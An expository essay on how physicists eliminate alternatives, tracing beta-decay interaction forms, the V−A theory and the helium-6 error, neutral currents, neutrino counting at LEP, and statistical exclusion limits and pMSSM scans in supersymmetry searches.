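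In beta decay, a neutron in a nucleus turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino (which physicists often call a neutrino). In 1934 Enrico Fermi described this as an interaction of four particles at a single point. Relativity limits the forms this interaction can take, because observers moving relative to each other must agree on the physics. Each particle is described by four components, so there are 16 ways to combine the components of two particles. Relativity sorts these combinations into five groups: one scalar (S), four vector (V), six tensor (T), four axial-vector (A) and one pseudoscalar (P).

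According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Articulation of Theory*, Wolfgang Pauli had already shown that the interaction in beta decay could take only five forms, and Fermi chose the vector form by analogy with electromagnetism. The list is complete only if the interaction does not depend on how quickly the particles' fields change from place to place, a condition stated in *Future directions in nuclear β decay at FRIB and beyond* (King, Glick-Magid and colleagues, 2026).

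Nature could also mix the forms. Since each of the five could be present or absent, there were 31 possible combinations. By the early 1950s physicists had eliminated most of them:

1. Some decays change the nucleus's spin in ways that only A or T allows. In 1951 Maria Goeppert Mayer and two colleagues identified 25 decays that required one of these forms.
2. Oxygen-14 decays from a state with no spin to another state with no spin. A and T forbid this, so S or V had to be present too.
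3. In 1937 Markus Fierz had shown that S and V together, or A and T together, would distort the energy spectrum of the electrons. Experimenters found no such distortion. Eight combinations remained.
4. Similar distortions were missing from the spectrum of promethium-147, a slower kind of decay. This ruled out V with T, S with A, and A with P.

The remaining combinations were S and T, with or without P, and V and A. In 1952 Albert Petschek and Robert Marshak found that only a mixture of T and P fitted the spectrum of a bismuth isotope known as radium E. They warned that an error of 0.1% in one correction could change a term in their result by up to 25%. A 1953 review nevertheless concluded that the correct law was STP. Another physicist then measured the spin of radium E and found a value incompatible with Petschek and Marshak's analysis, which removed the evidence for P.

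### Helium-6 points the wrong way

To decide between ST and VA, experimenters measured the directions in which the electron and the neutrino fly out. The probability of an angle θ between them is proportional to

1 + a(v/c) cos θ

where v is the electron's speed and c the speed of light. Hong, Sternberg and Garcia (2016), in *Helicity and nuclear β decay correlations*, derive the value of a for each form:

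| Kind of decay | Form | Predicted a |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear spins unchanged (Fermi) | V | +1 |
| Nuclear spins unchanged (Fermi) | S | −1 |
| Nuclear spins can flip (Gamow–Teller) | A | −1/3 |
| Nuclear spins can flip (Gamow–Teller) | T | +1/3 |

If a is positive, the electron and neutrino tend to leave in similar directions, and the nucleus recoils harder. Experimenters could rarely detect the neutrino, so they worked out its direction from the electron and the recoiling nucleus. Helium-6 was a good choice because it is light, releases a lot of energy and decays only through A or T.

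Brice Rustad and Stanley Ruby published such a measurement in 1953 and a fuller one in 1955. They let helium-6 gas into a small volume bounded by a thin aluminium hemisphere and counted electrons and recoiling nuclei that arrived together at various angles. Their value of 0.33 ± 0.08 matched the tensor prediction and was about eight standard deviations from the axial-vector one. Measurements on neon-19 also seemed to support S and T, and several reviews accepted the tensor form.

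### The parity experiments reopen the list

Until 1957 almost all physicists assumed that the laws of nature treat left and right alike, a symmetry called parity. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that they knew of no test of this in weak decays. Hadjiivanov (2018), in *Neutrino, parity violaton, V-A*, notes that Lee and Yang had overlooked experiments from 1928 and 1930 in which electrons from radioactive decay showed a preferred handedness. The experimenters had not been looking for parity violation, so their papers were hard to find for anyone seeking evidence of it.

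Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues lined up the spins of cobalt-60 nuclei and counted the electrons emitted in each direction. If parity held, equal numbers would leave along the spin and against it. Richard Feynman had offered odds of 50 to 1 against an asymmetry. But the counts varied as 1 + α cos θ, where θ is now the angle from the nuclear spin and α was about −0.4, so more electrons left against the spin. Leon Lederman's group found a similar asymmetry of about −1/3 in muon decay.

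The discovery at first made the list longer. Each of the five forms now needed two constants, one for its parity-conserving part and one for its parity-violating part, so there were ten unknown numbers. The discovery also weakened some earlier eliminations. Fierz's distortion disappears if the two interfering forms produce neutrinos of opposite handedness, a possibility physicists had not considered while they believed parity was conserved. In the spring of 1957, some of them therefore seriously considered a mixture of V and T that they had already excluded.

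The cobalt result did not settle the choice between A and T either. Sudarshan and Marshak (1994) recall in *Origin of the Universal V-A Theory* that it fit both the axial-vector form with a left-handed neutrino and the tensor form with a right-handed one. Physicists relied on helium-6 measurements to decide, and these favoured T, but the muon experiments pointed to V and A. If both results were right, the weak force took one form in nuclei and another in muons, although its strength was about the same in both.

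### Overriding the evidence

George Sudarshan and his graduate supervisor, Marshak, proposed in September 1957 that every weak decay has the same form, an equal mixture of V and A. Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann proposed the same form in *Theory of the Fermi Interaction*, submitted that month. Physicists call it V−A, after the relative sign of the two parts. Weak decays take this form if only the left-handed component of each particle's field takes part in the interaction, because S, T and P all couple a left-handed component to a right-handed one. The ten constants then reduce to one, the overall strength of the force.

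Both pairs of theorists knew that the evidence was against them. Feynman and Gell-Mann said in their abstract that the theory disagreed with helium-6 and with the apparent rarity of pions decaying to electrons. In a review with Arthur Rosenfeld, Gell-Mann had called the idea the "last stand" of a universal weak force. Sudarshan and Marshak listed four results that had to be wrong if the theory was right: the helium-6 correlation, the pion decays, the polarization of electrons from muons, and the asymmetry in the decay of polarized neutrons. They wrote that "all of these experiments should be redone" and that if any of the results stood, physicists would have to abandon the theory or one of two assumptions about neutrinos.

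Consistency didn't require the force to be universal, so a theorist could have preferred ST in nuclei and VA in muons without contradicting relativity or quantum mechanics. But Sudarshan and Marshak had reason to doubt some of the experiments, because the data on beta decay already conflicted. A measurement on argon-35, which decays mainly without changing nuclear spins, favoured V, while helium-6 favoured T, and Felix Boehm had told them in July about a result on scandium-46 that excluded the combination of V and T. At least one experiment therefore had to be wrong, whichever theory was right. By naming the experiments they doubted, Sudarshan and Marshak also gave experimenters a clear way to prove the theory wrong.

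In 1958 Wu and Arthur Schwarzschild re-examined the helium-6 experiment, partly by building a physical model of its gas system. They found that about 12% of the gas had been outside the volume where Rustad and Ruby assumed it decayed. Rustad and Ruby had therefore assigned the wrong angles to those decays, which changed the correlation considerably. Their uncertainty of 0.08 had not allowed for this faulty auxiliary assumption. A new experiment gave −0.39 ± 0.02, which clearly favoured the axial-vector interaction, although it was nearly three standard deviations beyond the predicted −1/3. *Improved Limit on Tensor Currents in the Weak Interaction* (Burkey, Savard and colleagues, 2022) gives a corrected value of −0.3308 ± 0.0030 from a 1963 measurement, which is within one standard deviation of the prediction.

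According to Sudarshan and Marshak, experimenters had redone all four measurements within a year and a half of the proposal, and the new results agreed with V−A. The pion result was especially informative. A pion has no spin, so the two particles it decays into must have the same handedness, and V−A makes this very unlikely for a light particle such as an electron. Pions should therefore decay to electrons only about once for every 10,000 decays to muons. The new measurement of this ratio was (0.93 ± 0.37) × 10⁻⁴. Maurice Goldhaber, Lee Grodzins and Andrew Sunyar also determined the neutrino's handedness from the radiation emitted after a europium nucleus captures an electron. The neutrino was left-handed, as the axial-vector reading of the cobalt experiment required.

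These experiments showed that V and A dominate, but not that the other forms are absent. Burkey and colleagues tested for a tensor part by trapping lithium-8 ions, about 100 at a time, and analysing some 290,000 decays. They found *a* = −0.3325 ± 0.0013 (statistical) ± 0.0019 (systematic). For helium-6, *The Role of Ab Initio Beta-Decay Calculations in Light Nuclei* (2026) gives −0.3331 ± 0.0032 after new corrections for nuclear structure. Both values agree with −1/3. But *a* depends on the square of the tensor strength, so a tensor force a few per cent as strong as the axial-vector force could still go undetected.

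King and colleagues describe a three-standard-deviation hint of such a force in a combined analysis that allows for right-handed neutrinos. The hint comes entirely from neutron decay, chiefly from one experiment, and they advise against making too much of it. They note that earlier analyses had found similar discrepancies in quite different neutron data. Their caution seems sensible given the history of helium-6.

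### Did neutral currents exist?

V−A described the decays physicists had seen, but at high energies it gave probabilities greater than one. Gauge theories offered a remedy, and in 1971 Gerard 't Hooft showed how they could give finite predictions for the weak force. Theorists soon produced many models.

The models had to keep the rates of certain processes, such as a neutrino and an antineutrino turning into two W particles, from growing too fast with energy. They did this mainly by adding a heavy neutral particle, now called the Z, or by adding heavy relatives of the electron, as Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow did in 1972 in a model whose only neutral force carrier was the photon. Some models did both. If the Z existed, a neutrino could exchange one with a nucleus and remain a neutrino, a process physicists call a neutral current. In every weak process known until then, the neutrino had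 turned into an electron or a muon.

The list was less secure than the list of five forms, because nobody had proved that the weak force had to obey a gauge theory or that theorists had tried every symmetry. But the first question, whether neutrinos could scatter in this way at an observable rate, had only two answers.

In 1973 physicists at CERN announced that they had found neutrino and antineutrino collisions that produced a spray of particles but no muon. They had sent beams of both into Gargamelle, a large bubble chamber filled with a heavy liquid. In the neutrino beam they found 102 events without a muon and 428 with one, and in the antineutrino beam they found 64 without and 148 with. After corrections, the ratio of events without a muon to events with one was about 0.21 for neutrinos and 0.45 for antineutrinos.

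Neutrons could have produced the same pattern. Neutrinos that struck the material around the chamber would release neutrons, which could enter unseen and collide with the liquid. But neutrons don't travel far through a dense liquid, so their collisions should have become rarer with distance into the chamber. The candidate events were instead spread out much as neutrino collisions were. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), the historian Peter Galison found that this comparison convinced some members of the group, while others gave more weight to a single photograph of a neutrino striking an electron. As first designed, a rival experiment in the United States could not have made the discovery, because it recorded an event only if a muon appeared.

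The discovery excluded models without neutral currents, including the original model of Georgi and Glashow. Every model that had a Z with suitable couplings survived. The simplest was the theory of Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam, which built on earlier work by Glashow. This theory relates all the couplings of the Z to one adjustable number, written sin²θ and called s here. But Gargamelle's result didn't show whether the Z couples differently to left-handed and right-handed electrons.

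### Polarized electrons at SLAC

The Weinberg–Salam theory pairs the left-handed electron with the neutrino and leaves the right-handed electron without a partner. Hybrid models kept the same symmetry but paired the right-handed electron with a new heavy neutral particle. This small change removed the strongest parity-violating effect predicted in heavy atoms.

The Weinberg–Salam theory predicted that bismuth vapour would rotate the polarization of light passing through it by roughly a ten-millionth of a radian. In 1977 groups at Oxford and the University of Washington reported rotations consistent with zero. Physicists at Novosibirsk then found the predicted effect in bismuth, and a group at Berkeley later reported a positive result in thallium. The effect was difficult to calculate in atoms with so many electrons, so a disagreement between measurement and prediction might have come from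 an error in the calculation.

At the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC), Charles Prescott, Richard Taylor and their colleagues avoided atoms with many electrons. In 1978 they fired polarized electrons at liquid deuterium, whose nuclei each contain one proton and one neutron, and compared how often right-handed and left-handed electrons scattered. Most electrons scatter by exchanging a photon, which treats both kinds alike. The occasional exchange of a Z interferes with this and creates a small difference. If A is the difference divided by the sum of the two rates, and Q² measures how hard the electron is struck, a simple calculation with the Weinberg–Salam theory gives

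A/Q² ≈ −1.62 × 10⁻⁴ × [(1 − 20s/9) + (1 − 4s)g]

Here g depends on the fraction of its energy that the electron loses. In the 1978 measurement this fraction averaged 0.21, which makes g about 0.23. Neutrino experiments had suggested that s was also about 0.23, so the theory predicted about −8.2 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV². The measured value was (−9.5 ± 1.6) × 10⁻⁵, within one standard deviation of the prediction. The negative sign means that left-handed electrons scattered slightly more often.

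The difference between the rates was only about 15 parts in 100,000 for fully polarized electrons, so the experimenters needed to show that it was real. They reversed the polarization at random from one pulse of electrons to the next. They also changed the beam energy, which changed how far the electrons' spins turned in the magnets on the way to the target. At 17.8 GeV the spins pointed sideways and the difference vanished, as expected for a real effect.

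In hybrid models, the first term in the brackets is zero and the second becomes (2 − 4s)g. For the same value of s, they predict only about −4 × 10⁻⁵, and the asymmetry should shrink towards zero for electrons that lose little energy. The SLAC group measured this dependence in a second run. Even when they adjusted s to suit the hybrid model, the probability of a fit that poor was 6 × 10⁻⁴. The Weinberg–Salam theory fitted well, with s equal to 0.224 ± 0.020.

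The sociologist Andrew Pickering and the physicist Allan Franklin disagree about how much this settled. Both think physicists accepted the Weinberg–Salam theory because of the SLAC result. But Pickering argues that theorists could have devised further variants to reconcile the SLAC result with those from Oxford and Washington. Recipes for such variants had existed since 1972. Franklin answers that theorists had no good reason to do so, since the atomic results were uncertain and conflicted with one another. Pickering is right that the experiment excluded a class of models rather than every conceivable alternative. However, his variants would have had to explain two null results that other groups had already contradicted. Those null results turned out to be wrong, which would have removed the motivation for the variants. Later atomic experiments agreed with the theory, and a 1997 measurement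 in caesium reached a precision of 0.35%.

The theory also predicted the mass of the W from s and the known strengths of the electromagnetic and weak forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the prediction as 82 ± 2.4 GeV. The two CERN experiments that discovered the W in 1983 measured its mass as 81 ± 5 GeV and as 80 GeV with an uncertainty of 6 to 10 GeV. A hybrid model could have predicted a W of similar mass, so the agreement supported the shared gauge theory more than Weinberg and Salam's treatment of the electron. It also did not rule out additional, heavier force carriers whose effects the SLAC experiment was too imprecise to detect.

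### Counting neutrinos with the Z

Once physicists knew how the Z interacts, they could use it to count the types of neutrino. Consistency alone doesn't determine the number of generations, but that number must be whole, and there can be at most eight complete generations if the strong force is to weaken at high energies.

A Z decays so quickly that its mass is not sharply defined. When physicists collide electrons with positrons and plot the number of Zs against the collision energy, they see a peak. Every type of particle that the Z can decay into makes the peak wider, including types that nobody has detected. According to the Standard Model, each type of light neutrino adds about 167 MeV to the width. A fourth type would also lower the peak by about 12%, because more of the decays would be invisible.

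Four experiments at CERN's Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) recorded about 17 million Z decays between 1989 and 1995. They measured the total width and subtracted the part due to decays they could see:

1. The total width was 2,495.2 MeV.
2. Decays to quarks accounted for 1,744.4 MeV and decays to charged leptons (electrons, muons and taus) for about 251.8 MeV.
3. This left 499.0 MeV for decays to invisible particles.
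4. Dividing by 167.2 MeV for each type of neutrino gives 2.98.

The experimenters used ratios of these quantities, which reduced some of the uncertainties. ALEPH, one of the four experiments, reported 3.27 ± 0.30 in 1989 from only about 3,000 decays to quarks. The final combined analysis, published in 2006, gave 2.9840 ± 0.0082. This was two standard deviations below three, and some theorists asked whether an unknown effect was reducing the Z's decays to neutrinos.

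The cause turned out to be more ordinary. The experimenters had estimated the number of collisions by counting electrons and positrons that scattered at small angles. The electric fields of the beams had slightly deflected these particles, which made the estimate about 0.1% too low. In 2020 Patrick Janot and Stanisław Jadach corrected this error and used an improved calculation of the scattering. The combined value became 2.9963 ± 0.0074, half a standard deviation from three.

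Four light neutrinos of the usual kind would therefore be more than 130 standard deviations away from the measured value. But the Z can't decay into a pair of neutrinos if each is heavier than half the Z's mass, about 45.6 GeV. It also wouldn't produce sterile neutrinos, which don't interact through the weak force, so any number of them could exist if they barely mix with the ordinary types. The experiments fixed only the number of light neutrinos that interact with the Z in the standard way.

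The answer also led to a prediction about the early universe. Three types of neutrino would have contributed a definite share of its energy, which affected the pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light astronomers can observe. The Standard Model predicts an effective number of neutrino types of 3.044, slightly above three because the neutrinos were not fully isolated from other particles when electrons and positrons annihilated. In 2018 the Planck satellite team reported 2.99 ± 0.17.

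### What made elimination work

In each case, physicists could list the candidates before the decisive measurement and explain why there were so few. For beta decay, the reasons were relativity and an assumption about how the fields enter the interaction. For the number of neutrinos, the reason was the known coupling of the Z. The list of neutral-current models depended more on what theorists had chosen to build. McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, divides this method into two steps, stating the possibilities and then eliminating them, and argues that the first is much harder to justify. The case of parity supports this, because physicists had left the parity-violating versions of the five forms off their list without any evidence from weak decays to justify the omission.

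Physicists can also eliminate alternatives when no principle limits the list of candidates. In 1964 a Princeton group found that a long-lived neutral particle, the K₂⁰ meson, sometimes decayed into two pions. This seemed to violate CP, the symmetry that combines mirror reflection with exchanging particles and antiparticles. Theorists offered at least ten other explanations, among them an unseen extra particle, a shadow universe and a failure of the usual law of radioactive decay. By the end of 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments had counted against all of them. The variety of the proposals gave physicists some assurance that nobody had missed an obvious alternative, but not the kind they had from counting 16 combinations in five groups.

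The decisive measurements also separated predictions that were far apart. Axial-vector and tensor forces gave opposite signs for the angular correlation in helium-6 decay, and a fourth neutrino would have widened the Z by more than 100 times the final uncertainty on its invisible width. Such large differences made the results easy to interpret if the apparatus worked, but they did not protect against experimental errors, such as having 12% of the gas in the wrong place. Testing the surviving theory's later predictions was a better safeguard. V−A correctly predicted that neutrinos are left-handed and how often pions decay to electrons, and physicists could check both without measuring the angles in helium-6 decay.

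When only two candidates remain, refuting one also narrows the list to the other. Refuting the tensor form in 1958 left the vector (V) and axial vector (A) forms, whereas in 1934 it would have left physicists to choose among many mixtures of the other four forms.

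## How does an experiment exclude part of a model's range, and how far can the result be trusted?

The experiments that settled beta decay and counted the types of neutrino had to distinguish between a few candidates with very different predictions. Most searches for new particles exclude only part of a model's parameter space. Experimenters count collisions of a chosen kind and work out which parameter values predict more than they observe. The statistics are usually trustworthy, but the resulting limit also depends on what the experimenters assume about the rest of the model, which can affect it far more than the statistics do.

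### From collisions to a limit

The ATLAS Collaboration (2024), in *ATLAS Run 2 searches for electroweak production of supersymmetric particles*, describes the usual steps at the Large Hadron Collider:

1. The experimenters choose a signal region, a set of conditions that collisions producing the new particle should often meet and other collisions should rarely meet.
2. They estimate the background, which is the number of events (recorded collisions) that known processes should contribute. They simulate these processes and adjust the simulation to match control regions, which contain similar collisions but very few that would involve the new particle.
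3. For each choice of the model's parameters, they predict the signal, the average number of extra events. It equals the production rate times the amount of data times the fraction of events that meet the conditions.
4. They count the events in the signal region and exclude the parameter values that predicted too many.

Physicists measure production rates in femtobarns. In the data that ATLAS used, a process with a rate of one femtobarn would have happened about 140 times, and a process at 0.07 femtobarns about ten times. If 30% of those ten events met the conditions, the predicted signal would be three events.

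In the simplest case, known processes contribute no background and the experimenters see no events. If a model predicts *s* events on average, the probability of seeing none is e^(−*s*), which falls to 0.05 when *s* is about 3.0. The experimenters therefore exclude every parameter value that predicts more than about three events. Heavier particles are harder to produce, so the predicted signal usually shrinks as the mass increases. The exclusion limit is the mass at which the predicted signal drops to three events.

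The 5% is a convention. It means that if the particle exists with parameters in the tested range, the experiment has at most a 5% chance of wrongly excluding it. It doesn't mean that the particle has a 95% probability of not existing, because that probability also depends on how probable its existence was beforehand. Excluded values also aren't all equally improbable. Seeing no events divides the odds on a model that predicted three events by about 20, and on one that predicted ten by about 22,000.

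Physicists demand much stronger evidence for a discovery than for an exclusion, normally an excess of five standard deviations, which background alone would produce about once in 3.5 million experiments. A later discovery can therefore overturn an exclusion at 95% confidence. Before the Large Hadron Collider started running, experiments at LEP had excluded a Standard Model Higgs boson lighter than 114.4 GeV at 95% confidence. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, point out that if a significant signal had appeared below that mass, most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery.

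### Why physicists use a ratio

Rejecting every hypothesis that makes the data less than 5% likely gives absurd results when the background happens to be low. Suppose known processes should contribute three events on average, but the experimenters see none. Even if no new particle exists, the probability of this is e^(−3), just under 5%. The rule would therefore exclude a signal averaging a thousandth of an event, which the experiment could not have detected.

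To prevent this, physicists compare two probabilities. If they observe *n* events, they calculate

CLs = P(*n* or fewer events | signal and background) / P(*n* or fewer events | background only)

and exclude the signal if CLs is below 0.05. In the example, the ratio is e^(−(*s*+3)) / e^(−3), or e^(−*s*), so the limit is again about three events. The lucky shortage of background no longer helps to exclude a signal that the experiment couldn't have seen.

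If the experimenters had seen the three events they expected, the denominator would be 0.65, and they could exclude only signals of more than about 5.4 events. Background weakens the limit because some of the three events might have come from the new particle. Real searches combine many regions and allow for errors in the background estimate, but ATLAS applies the same threshold of 0.05 to the result.

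The ratio makes exclusions cautious. Its denominator is never more than one, so whenever CLs is below 0.05, the probability in the numerator is too, often by a wide margin. Experimenters therefore wrongly exclude a real signal less than 5% of the time, provided their estimates of the signal and background are right.

### Searching at many masses

Experimenters who don't know a particle's mass have to look for it at many masses, and this weakens any discovery they claim. Suppose they test 100 masses, and background alone has a one in 1,000 chance of producing an excess of a given size at each. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing at least one such excess is almost 10%. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. They distinguish the local probability of an excess at one mass from the global probability of an equally large excess anywhere in the search.

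The global probability depends on which analyses count as part of the search. Grosso and colleagues note that an excess of three standard deviations might impress a graduate student who had done one analysis, but not the head of an experiment that had done hundreds. An earlier search at the CDF experiment in the United States scanned 5,036 distributions in 399 classes of events. To account for this, its physicists simulated the whole search many times with background alone and recorded the largest excess each time.

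Testing many masses doesn't make a false exclusion more likely, because a particle has only one mass. If a Z′ boson has a mass of 3,000 GeV, only the test at 3,000 GeV can wrongly exclude it. The chance of that error is at most 5%, even if the experiment also tests 99 other masses.

The problem would return if experimenters tested the same parameter values in several ways and kept whichever result excluded them. With eight independent searches, each with a 5% chance of wrongly excluding a real particle, the chance that at least one does so is 34%. When ATLAS had eight searches, it used only the one with the best expected limit for each model. This choice didn't favour whichever search happened to see the fewest events, because the expected limit is the one a search should set if there is no signal.

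### Do published limits behave as they should?

Experimenters usually publish an expected limit, with two bands around it, along with the observed limit. Readers assume that, without a signal, the observed limit would fall within the inner band in 68.3% of cases and within the outer one in 95.4%. Outsiders can use the bands to test the statistics, because too many observed limits would fall outside them if experimenters underestimated their uncertainties.

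Sahin and Özcan (2026), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results*, checked this for 55 papers that ATLAS and CMS published between 2020 and 2025, with nearly 400 exclusion plots. The papers cover particles such as leptoquarks and heavy neutrinos, but not supersymmetry. Only 59% of the plots had their numbers in the field's public database, so Sahin and Özcan extracted the curves from the graphics files. They gave each group of similar plots equal weight:

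| | Inside the inner band | Inside the outer band |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal share | 68.3% | 95.4% |
| CMS | 66.1 ± 4.4% | 95.3 ± 1.9% |
| ATLAS | 73.3 ± 7.6% | 99.2 ± 0.4% |

The CMS limits fall inside the bands about as often as expected. The ATLAS limits fall inside the outer band too often, which suggests that the bands are too wide. Sahin and Özcan think the most likely explanation is a combination of overestimated uncertainties and searches that expect very few events. In their simulations of a search that expects one background event, 92% of observed limits fell inside the inner band and none fell below it, because the count can't go below zero. Some experimenters may also have made their bands too wide by calculating them after fitting the background to the data, but their papers don't state which method they used.

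If ATLAS overestimated its uncertainties, its limits are probably weaker than necessary, which makes false exclusions less likely. However, the bands describe what should happen without a signal. A physicist who predicted the signal wrongly would get a wrong exclusion even if every observed limit fell where it should. The faulty gas volume in the helium-6 experiment was a similar error.

### Two parameters or nineteen

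Predicting the signal requires assumptions about the whole model. The minimal supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model has more than a hundred adjustable numbers, too many to plot, so experimenters usually report limits for simplified models with two or three. A simplified model typically includes one way of producing the new particles and one way for them to decay, and leaves out all other new particles.

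In a typical search, published in November 2026, the CMS Collaboration looked for pairs of electrons or muons accompanied by missing momentum (*Search for supersymmetric particle pair production in final states*). Supersymmetry predicts charged particles called charginos and neutral ones called neutralinos, which are partners of the Higgs boson and of the carriers of the electroweak force. The lightest neutralino would escape the detector unseen and carry momentum away. CMS found no excess of such events and excluded charginos with masses up to 1,120 GeV in a simplified model.

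A chargino lighter than 1,120 GeV could still exist if it doesn't always decay in the way the simplified model assumes. Suppose that model predicts eight events and the limit is three. If each of the two charginos in a collision decays in the assumed way only half the time, only a quarter of the collisions will look as expected. The prediction then falls to two events, below the limit, so the result doesn't exclude a model with the same masses.

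To study more realistic cases, physicists use the phenomenological minimal supersymmetric standard model, or pMSSM. It reduces the hundred or more numbers to 19 by assuming, for example, that the partners of the first two generations of matter have equal masses. Physicists choose many points in this 19-dimensional space, simulate the collisions each would produce, and check which points existing searches exclude.

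### What survived the scans

ATLAS's latest published scan concentrated on charginos and neutralinos. ATLAS drew 20,000 points at random, uniformly in each parameter it varied. It set the masses of many of the other partner particles to 10,000 GeV, putting them out of reach. It then removed points that failed to give a sensible set of particles or conflicted with basic limits from LEP and the mass of the Higgs boson, which left 12,280. To these it applied eight searches, along with its own measurements of the Higgs. A fast simulation settled most cases, and ATLAS ran a detailed simulation of the detector for the 5–10% that were unclear.

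A second scan looked for models whose lightest neutralino was mainly a bino, a partner of one of the electroweak force carriers, and did not produce too much dark matter. Only 8,897 of its 437,500 points met the conditions. The other possibilities were a lightest neutralino that was mainly a wino, which partners another of these force carriers, or mainly a higgsino, which partners the Higgs boson. The surviving shares, calculated from ATLAS's percentages, were:

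| Lightest neutralino | After ATLAS results | After also applying other particle measurements | After also applying dark matter constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly bino | 88.4% | 53.3% | 1.1% |
| Mainly higgsino | 92.8% | 66.1% | 22.7% |
| Mainly wino | 51.3% | 32.5% | 17.0% |
| Mainly bino, second scan | 71.7% | 46.6% | 15.9% |

A search for short tracks that suddenly stop accounted for most of the excluded wino models. In many wino models the chargino is only slightly heavier than the neutralino, so it lives long enough to leave such a track. This search alone excluded 45.7% of the wino models, but only 0.1% of the other models in the first scan.

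Simplified models had both overstated and understated what was excluded. Inside the boundary that ATLAS had drawn for one of them, the scan excluded nearly all the points only at very low masses. But it also excluded many points outside the boundary. These were largely wino models that the search for short tracks could detect, whereas the simplified model assumed that the lightest neutralino was a bino. For the gluino, the partner of the particle that carries the strong force, the limit from simplified models is about 2,300 GeV. *ATLAS SUSY Summary* (Guo, Cai and Liu, 2025) reports preliminary results from a broader ATLAS scan that show almost complete exclusion only up to 1,500 GeV. That scan was one of three that ATLAS had not yet finished.

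The simulations also have to be right. *On the coverage of electroweak-inos within the pMSSM with SModelS* (2025) re-examined the first ATLAS scan and found some points with a feature that the pMSSM shouldn't produce. The probable cause was insufficient numerical precision in the program that calculated the particles' masses.

CMS scanned all 19 parameters using about 500,000 points. The version described in *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025) used seven searches. CMS favoured points that agreed with earlier measurements instead of sampling evenly. It mapped how the share of surviving points varies with the particles' masses. The share is zero in some regions and close to 100% where the searches had no sensitivity. *Phenomenological MSSM interpretation of CMS searches in pp collisions at 13 TeV* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) reports that the data heavily disfavoured charginos only below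 about 200 GeV, a small fraction of the limit in simplified models. Very few surviving points both gave the right amount of dark matter and avoided delicate cancellations between large numbers.

*Phenomenological MSSM Interpretation of CMS Run 2 Searches* (KT, 2026), the newest account of the CMS scan, gives an example of how surviving models gain probability. Gluinos heavier than about 5,000 GeV are beyond the collider's reach, but their posterior probability rose above its prior value because the data disfavoured lighter ones. KT concludes that it is "premature" to think supersymmetry at accessible energies is close to exclusion, and notes that the tau's supersymmetric partner remains almost unconstrained.

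### How the choice of range changes the answer

The share of points that survives depends on how physicists choose the points, just as the effect of a null result depends on how they weight a theory's versions. The ATLAS paper warns about this. In their slides, Guo and colleagues describe giving equal weight to equal intervals as "really just a choice".

Baer, Barger and Zhang (2026), in *pMSSM versus complete models and the excellent prospects for top-squark discovery*, show how much the choice of parameter ranges can matter. They first scanned a million points, letting most partner masses range up to 25,000 GeV and the gluino's mass parameter up to 50,000 GeV. In that scan, the collider seemed to have excluded only a tiny portion of the parameter space. When they lowered most of the maximums, including the gluino's to 5,000 GeV, the same experimental limits seemed to exclude about half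 of the smaller space.

Baer and colleagues also argue that most points in a typical scan are implausible. The scan varies the 19 numbers independently at low energy, so it ignores relations that theorists expect from physics at much higher energies. For instance, the strengths of the three forces would become nearly equal there if supersymmetry were true. In a model that includes such relations, many combinations of light partner particles are impossible because empty space would acquire an electric or colour charge. Calculations had therefore already excluded much of the range that the collider could reach, and Baer and colleagues say that a discovery there would have been surprising. If they are right, the null results so far have made supersymmetry only a little less probable.

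Their alternative to the pMSSM also rests on theoretical prejudices, namely expectations from string theory and the idea that large numbers should not have to cancel to give the observed mass of the Higgs boson. Someone who doubts either one has no reason to prefer their model. But the model does predict that, in its most plausible regions, the lighter partner of the top quark has a mass of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 GeV. The upgraded collider should be able to search nearly all of that range.

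Another way to avoid the dispute over weights is to ask whether any version with given masses still fits. *What has the LHC told us about the electroweakino sector* (2026) excludes a pair of chargino and lightest-neutralino masses only if even the best-fitting version makes the data less than about 1/22 as probable as they would be without new particles. An earlier fit by the same group, using about a quarter of the data from the collider's second run, excluded no pair of masses, but the new fit, using the full data, excludes some. This test answers a narrower question than the share of versions that survive, but adding many implausible points to the scan can't change its result.

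### Learning what is possible

The philosopher Michela Massimi argues that scans like these give physicists modal knowledge, which is knowledge of what is possible or impossible. On her view, a point in the pMSSM describes a way nature could be, given the laws and data that physicists already accept, and it need not represent a particle that anyone believes in. A scan shows which of these possibilities experiments have excluded and which remain open.

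This answers the claim that refuting a badly motivated theory teaches nothing. A physicist who thinks supersymmetry is false can still learn from a scan that a 300 GeV chargino is compatible with every search so far. One surviving point refutes the claim that the collider has excluded all charginos that light. ATLAS published six surviving models with light charginos and neutralinos from its scan so that experimenters could design searches for them. Guo and colleagues complain, however, that such feedback arrives about five years late.

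Physicists also learn fairly little from knowing that a model is possible. Nobody has yet excluded a surviving model, but a new calculation could still show that it is inconsistent. Scans leave most combinations of parameter values untried. Testing just one high and one low value of each of 19 parameters would take 2¹⁹, or 524,288, points, slightly more than CMS used. Many of the parameters hardly affect a given search, so the gaps matter less than they might seem to. But if a scan finds no survivors in some region, physicists can't be certain that none exist. Hossenfelder's complaint about endless unmotivated models also applies to possibilities that nobody has a reason to care about.

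### Why a null result can be clearer than a signal

Some argue that negative results give physicists secure constraints, whereas positive results remain ambiguous. When experimenters find an excess, they still have to work out the cause, and several models may fit. CMS found a few points in its scan that matched slight excesses in the data, and displayed four, each with a significance of two to three standard deviations. Even if the excesses had been real, physicists would have needed further measurements to choose among such models. A null result, by contrast, counts against every model that predicts enough events of that kind, including models nobody has written down yet.

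Searches for dark matter show both the strength and the limits of this argument. Physicists use detectors deep underground to look for atomic nuclei that recoil when a dark matter particle hits them. For particles of a given mass and speed, the number of recoils depends on how many particles pass through the detector multiplied by how strongly each interacts. A signal would fix only this product, so physicists couldn't tell from the rate alone whether they had found a common particle that interacts weakly or a rarer one that interacts more strongly. If they see nothing, they can exclude both kinds wherever the product is large enough that they should have seen recoils.

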